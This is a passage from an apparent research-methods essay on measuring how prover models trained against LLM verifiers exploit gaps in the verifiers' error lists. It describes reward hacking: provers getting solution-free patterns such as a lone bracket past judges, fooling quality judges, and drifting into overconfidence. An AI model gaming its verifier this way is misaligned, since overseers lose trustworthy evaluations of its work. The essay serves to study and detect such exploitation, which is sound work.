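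The following numbers are invented. Unit-conversion errors, such as treating 90 minutes as 0.9 hours, make up 8 percent of the untrained prover's errors. After training against the verifier, their share rises to 11 percent if the verifier's list of known errors includes them and to 24 percent if it doesn't. The first 3 points of the increase occur even when the errors are listed, so they may reflect how hard these errors are to spot. The other 13 points are due to leaving the errors off the list.

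If leaving out a type of error makes no difference, the verifier's skill at catching the other types probably carries over to it. Researchers can check for this before training any prover by measuring how often each verifier accepts the untrained prover's errors of the missing type.

The best comparison is with the full-list verifier, because verifiers whose lists omit some other error type distort the shares. Suppose that after training against the full-list verifier, 11 of a prover's 100 errors are unit-conversion errors. A verifier whose list omits sign errors might let in 20 more sign errors, and the share of unit-conversion errors would then fall to 9 percent even though there are still 11 of them.

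Some existing verifiers would suit this test. *EviGen* (2026) trains one to check the reasoning in model-written clinical explanations. To make its training data, GPT-4o-mini corrupted three to seven steps in each copy of a correct explanation, using five types of error. Rotation would therefore take six verifiers. Dropping every copy that contained the withheld type would remove about two-thirds of the corrupted copies, assuming that the types are equally common, and the verifier might then do worse just because it had less data. It would be better to replace the withheld errors with errors of the other types. The six single-type verifiers that Li and colleagues trained would be even easier to use, since leaving out a type only means leaving out one verifier.

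Examples of a withheld error type can also be mislabeled as another type and left in. When Yang and Li asked models for one type of error, the models often wrote a different one, so researchers would have to check the remaining examples. Researchers also can't remove what the verifier's underlying model had already learned about units, so rotation measures what the list adds to that.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* varies the prover's habits instead of the verifier's list. The researchers taught a model to produce 14 patterns that contain no solution, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:", and changed how common each one was from run to run. Provers exploited their judge in 12 of the main runs. In all 12, the first pattern they exploited was the one with the highest product of frequency and acceptance rate (p_k × a_k in the share formula). It was also the pattern with the highest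 acceptance rate in only six.

The same study ran a small test of what happens when a developer adds a missing type to the list. In four more runs, the researchers made the judge reject one pattern. In two of them, they blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often. This didn't change the outcome, because the prover was exploiting a different pattern. In the other two, they blocked the pattern that the prover had exploited before. This delayed exploitation by 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other, and then the prover exploited another pattern.

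Correcting one fault can also push a model toward another that nobody was tracking. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) penalized long answers during training. The average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56 to 41 percent. Training without the penalty caused neither the rise in confidence nor the drop in accuracy.

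Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a shift like this from a successful correction, even if the score uses each answer's true quality. Researchers therefore have to examine what the trained prover writes, and count other types of error besides the one they changed. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on such corrections, and none reported enough evidence to rule out a shift.

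### Describing errors before naming them

People labeling the errors should not know which prover wrote a solution or which error type its verifier lacked. They also need to confirm that each solution is wrong. Wang checked 300 answers that a judge had accepted and the scoring program had marked wrong, and found that the program had misread 17 of them. Twelve of the 17 came from the same pairing of prover and judge. In a comparison between provers, a cluster like that could be mistaken for a new type of error.

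Each labeler should describe the error in their own words before looking at the catalog. A labeler who reads the catalog first may force a new kind of error into the nearest listed type. Pham and colleagues also started with free descriptions, but they had a model write them and used them to build a catalog rather than to test one.

In a rotation experiment, the labelers' catalog should include every error type, even the one withheld from the verifier. Labelers can then mark the withheld errors by type, so nobody has to search for them among the uncategorized errors.

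Labelers should record severity separately from type. *Collaborative Reasoning Distillation via Cross-Feedback and Coherent Curation* (2026) combines them in one scale, which scores calculation and copying errors from 6.0 to 7.9, misapplied theorems from 3.0 to 5.9, and invented theorems below 3.0. On that scale, labelers could not record a large change in the severity of calculation errors without relabeling them as another type.

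A serious error can be easy to miss, so an error's severity doesn't show how subtle it is. Both 5 × 9 = 40 and 47 × 86 = 4,052 are calculation errors that can ruin a solution, but the second is much harder to see. One way to measure subtlety is to show each solution to new readers and record what share of them find the error within a minute. If that share fell from 90 to 50 percent for calculation errors while their number stayed the same, these errors would have become subtler without any change in the mix of error types.

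### How many errors to collect

Suppose researchers collect 300 errors from the untrained prover and 300 from the trained one. Labelers find no listed type for 30 of the first set (10 percent) and 75 of the second (25 percent). These numbers are also invented. The gap is 15 points, with a standard error of

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 300 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 300) ≈ 0.030

The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the gap, from about 9 to 21 points.

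This calculation treats the errors as independent, which may be wrong if several come from the same problem. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.53 between a verifier's mistakes on the same problem when a model answers each problem eight times. If uncatalogued errors clustered that strongly, 300 errors in groups of eight would provide only as much information as about 300 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) ≈ 64 independent ones, and the interval would run from about 2 to 28 points. Researchers can avoid this clustering by taking one error per problem from each prover.

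The interval also describes only one trained prover, and another run of the same training may end differently. In three of four runs by Wang with the same prover and judge, the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers had risen halfway from its starting value to 100 percent by steps 51, 88 and 90. In the fourth run, it had not risen that far by step 150.

Repeating the training makes the test a lot of work. For a list of six error types, the test requires seven verifiers. With three training runs against each verifier and 300 errors from each run, labelers would have to sort 6,300 errors.

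### Correcting for labeling mistakes

Labelers will put some listed errors under "other" and force some unlisted ones into a listed type. Write f for the share of listed errors that they wrongly send to "other", and m for the share of unlisted errors that they miss. If t is the true uncatalogued share, the share they report is

reported = t × (1 − m) + (1 − t) × f

and solving for t gives

t = (reported − f) / (1 − m − f)

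Epidemiologists make the same correction when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

With f at 5 percent and m at 20 percent, the reported 10 percent becomes (0.10 − 0.05) / 0.75, or about 7 percent, and the reported 25 percent becomes about 27 percent. The true gap is 20 points rather than the reported 15, because labeling mistakes shrink the difference between the two shares. The interval also widens to about 12 to 28 points, even if researchers know f and m exactly.

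The correction can go the other way if labelers make more mistakes on one prover's errors. Suppose the trained prover's listed errors are subtler, and labelers label 10 percent of them "other" instead of 5 percent. The prover's true uncatalogued share is then about 21 percent, and the gap is back to about 15 points.

Researchers therefore need separate estimates of f and m for each prover. They could get these by adding solutions whose errors are already known to those the labelers check, much as Hu and colleagues inserted known errors to test their checkers. The added errors should include types outside the catalog and be about as hard to spot as the prover's own, or the estimates will be too low or too high.

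### Types that nobody has seen yet

Even 75 uncatalogued errors will probably not include every type that the prover can make. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next uncatalogued error will be of a new type by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the number of uncatalogued errors seen. If 12 of the 75 are each the only one of their type, the estimate is 12/75, or 16 percent. New types would then make up about 4 percent of all the prover's errors.

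This works because an error picked at random from the 75 has a 12 in 75 chance of being a type that doesn't appear among the other 74. The next error has almost the same chance of being a type that doesn't appear among the 75.

The result depends on how finely labelers divide the errors, because narrower types are more likely to appear only once. An unusual description of a common error can also look like a new type. The estimate is also rough because only 12 types appeared once.

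The estimate fails while the prover is still training because it assumes that the next errors will come from the same distribution as the ones already collected, and training changes that distribution. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* trained provers with two planted patterns available. In four runs, the prover first exploited the more frequent pattern, although the judge accepted the other one more often. In three of the four, the other pattern had taken over by step 300. The same could happen with an error too rare to appear in a sample of 75, and the estimate would then be too low. If the prover instead settles on one error that always works, almost no new types appear and the estimate is too high.

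Researchers can still make this estimate for saved copies of the prover, since a copy's error distribution doesn't change. Estimates from several points in training would show whether new types of error were becoming more or less common, but they would not predict what the prover will do after the last copy was saved.

### Verifiers the prover never trained against

An error may get past a verifier because of a peculiarity of that model, because of a gap in its list, or because most models would miss it. Researchers can tell these cases apart by giving the same solution to other verifiers. A second verifier trained on the same list, but from a different random start, should often reject an error that depends on a peculiarity of the first. A verifier with the full list should reject an error that got through because of the gap. If verifiers with different lists and from different developers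 all accept the error, it is probably hard for models to spot.

Rotation already produces most of these verifiers. In the invented example, researchers could take the unit-conversion errors from the prover whose verifier lacked that type and score them with the full-list verifier. If it rejects most of them, then it matters whether the list includes the type, but if it accepts most of them, the prover has probably found versions that even a verifier trained on the type has trouble spotting.

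Other verifiers can't replace an answer key, because judges often share weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges together provided about as much information as two independent ones. They also describe provers trained against judges that reason before scoring. These provers' answers fooled the separate judge meant to measure true quality, and won 89.6 percent of comparisons on a test of creative writing.

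Researchers should also measure acceptance rates on the prover's own solutions at both the start and the end of training, as Gupta and Joshi recommend, because these rates can change. Wang's best judge went from accepting 22 percent of the larger prover's wrong answers to accepting 54 percent. The measurements should include errors that look easy to reject, since one small judge accepted 97 percent of the wrong answers that broke off at the length limit.

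### Controls in earlier studies

The table shows which controls the main training studies included. An exact reward comes from an answer key or a program that checks whether the real goal was met. A chosen gap is a weakness that the researchers built into the verifier or knew about in advance.

| Study | Untrained prover as baseline | Control run with exact reward | Chosen gap in the verifier | Errors counted by type |
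|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Zou and colleagues | No | Yes, for wrong answers | No | Two broad flaws |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Judges' mistakes only |
| Pham and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Egashira and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Chosen phrases only |
| Helff and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | One shortcut |
| Arunkumar and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Missing and irrelevant facts |
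| *Which Loopholes Get Found?* | Yes | No | One pattern blocked | 14 patterns |
| Wang | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Wang's judges had no list of error types. Their instructions asked only whether the final answer was correct, so counting errors by type can't show what effect a list would have.

Arunkumar and colleagues used every control in the table and came close to rotation. They removed each of the security gate's eight rules from the verifier in turn, and each removal changed between 2 and 10 percent of the verifier's decisions. But they trained provers against only one of these verifiers, and removing a rule isn't the same as removing a type of error.

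Chi and Wang's formal logic problems might suit the full test, since a program can check each step. People would still have to sort the prover's errors by type, but they would not have to decide which steps were wrong.
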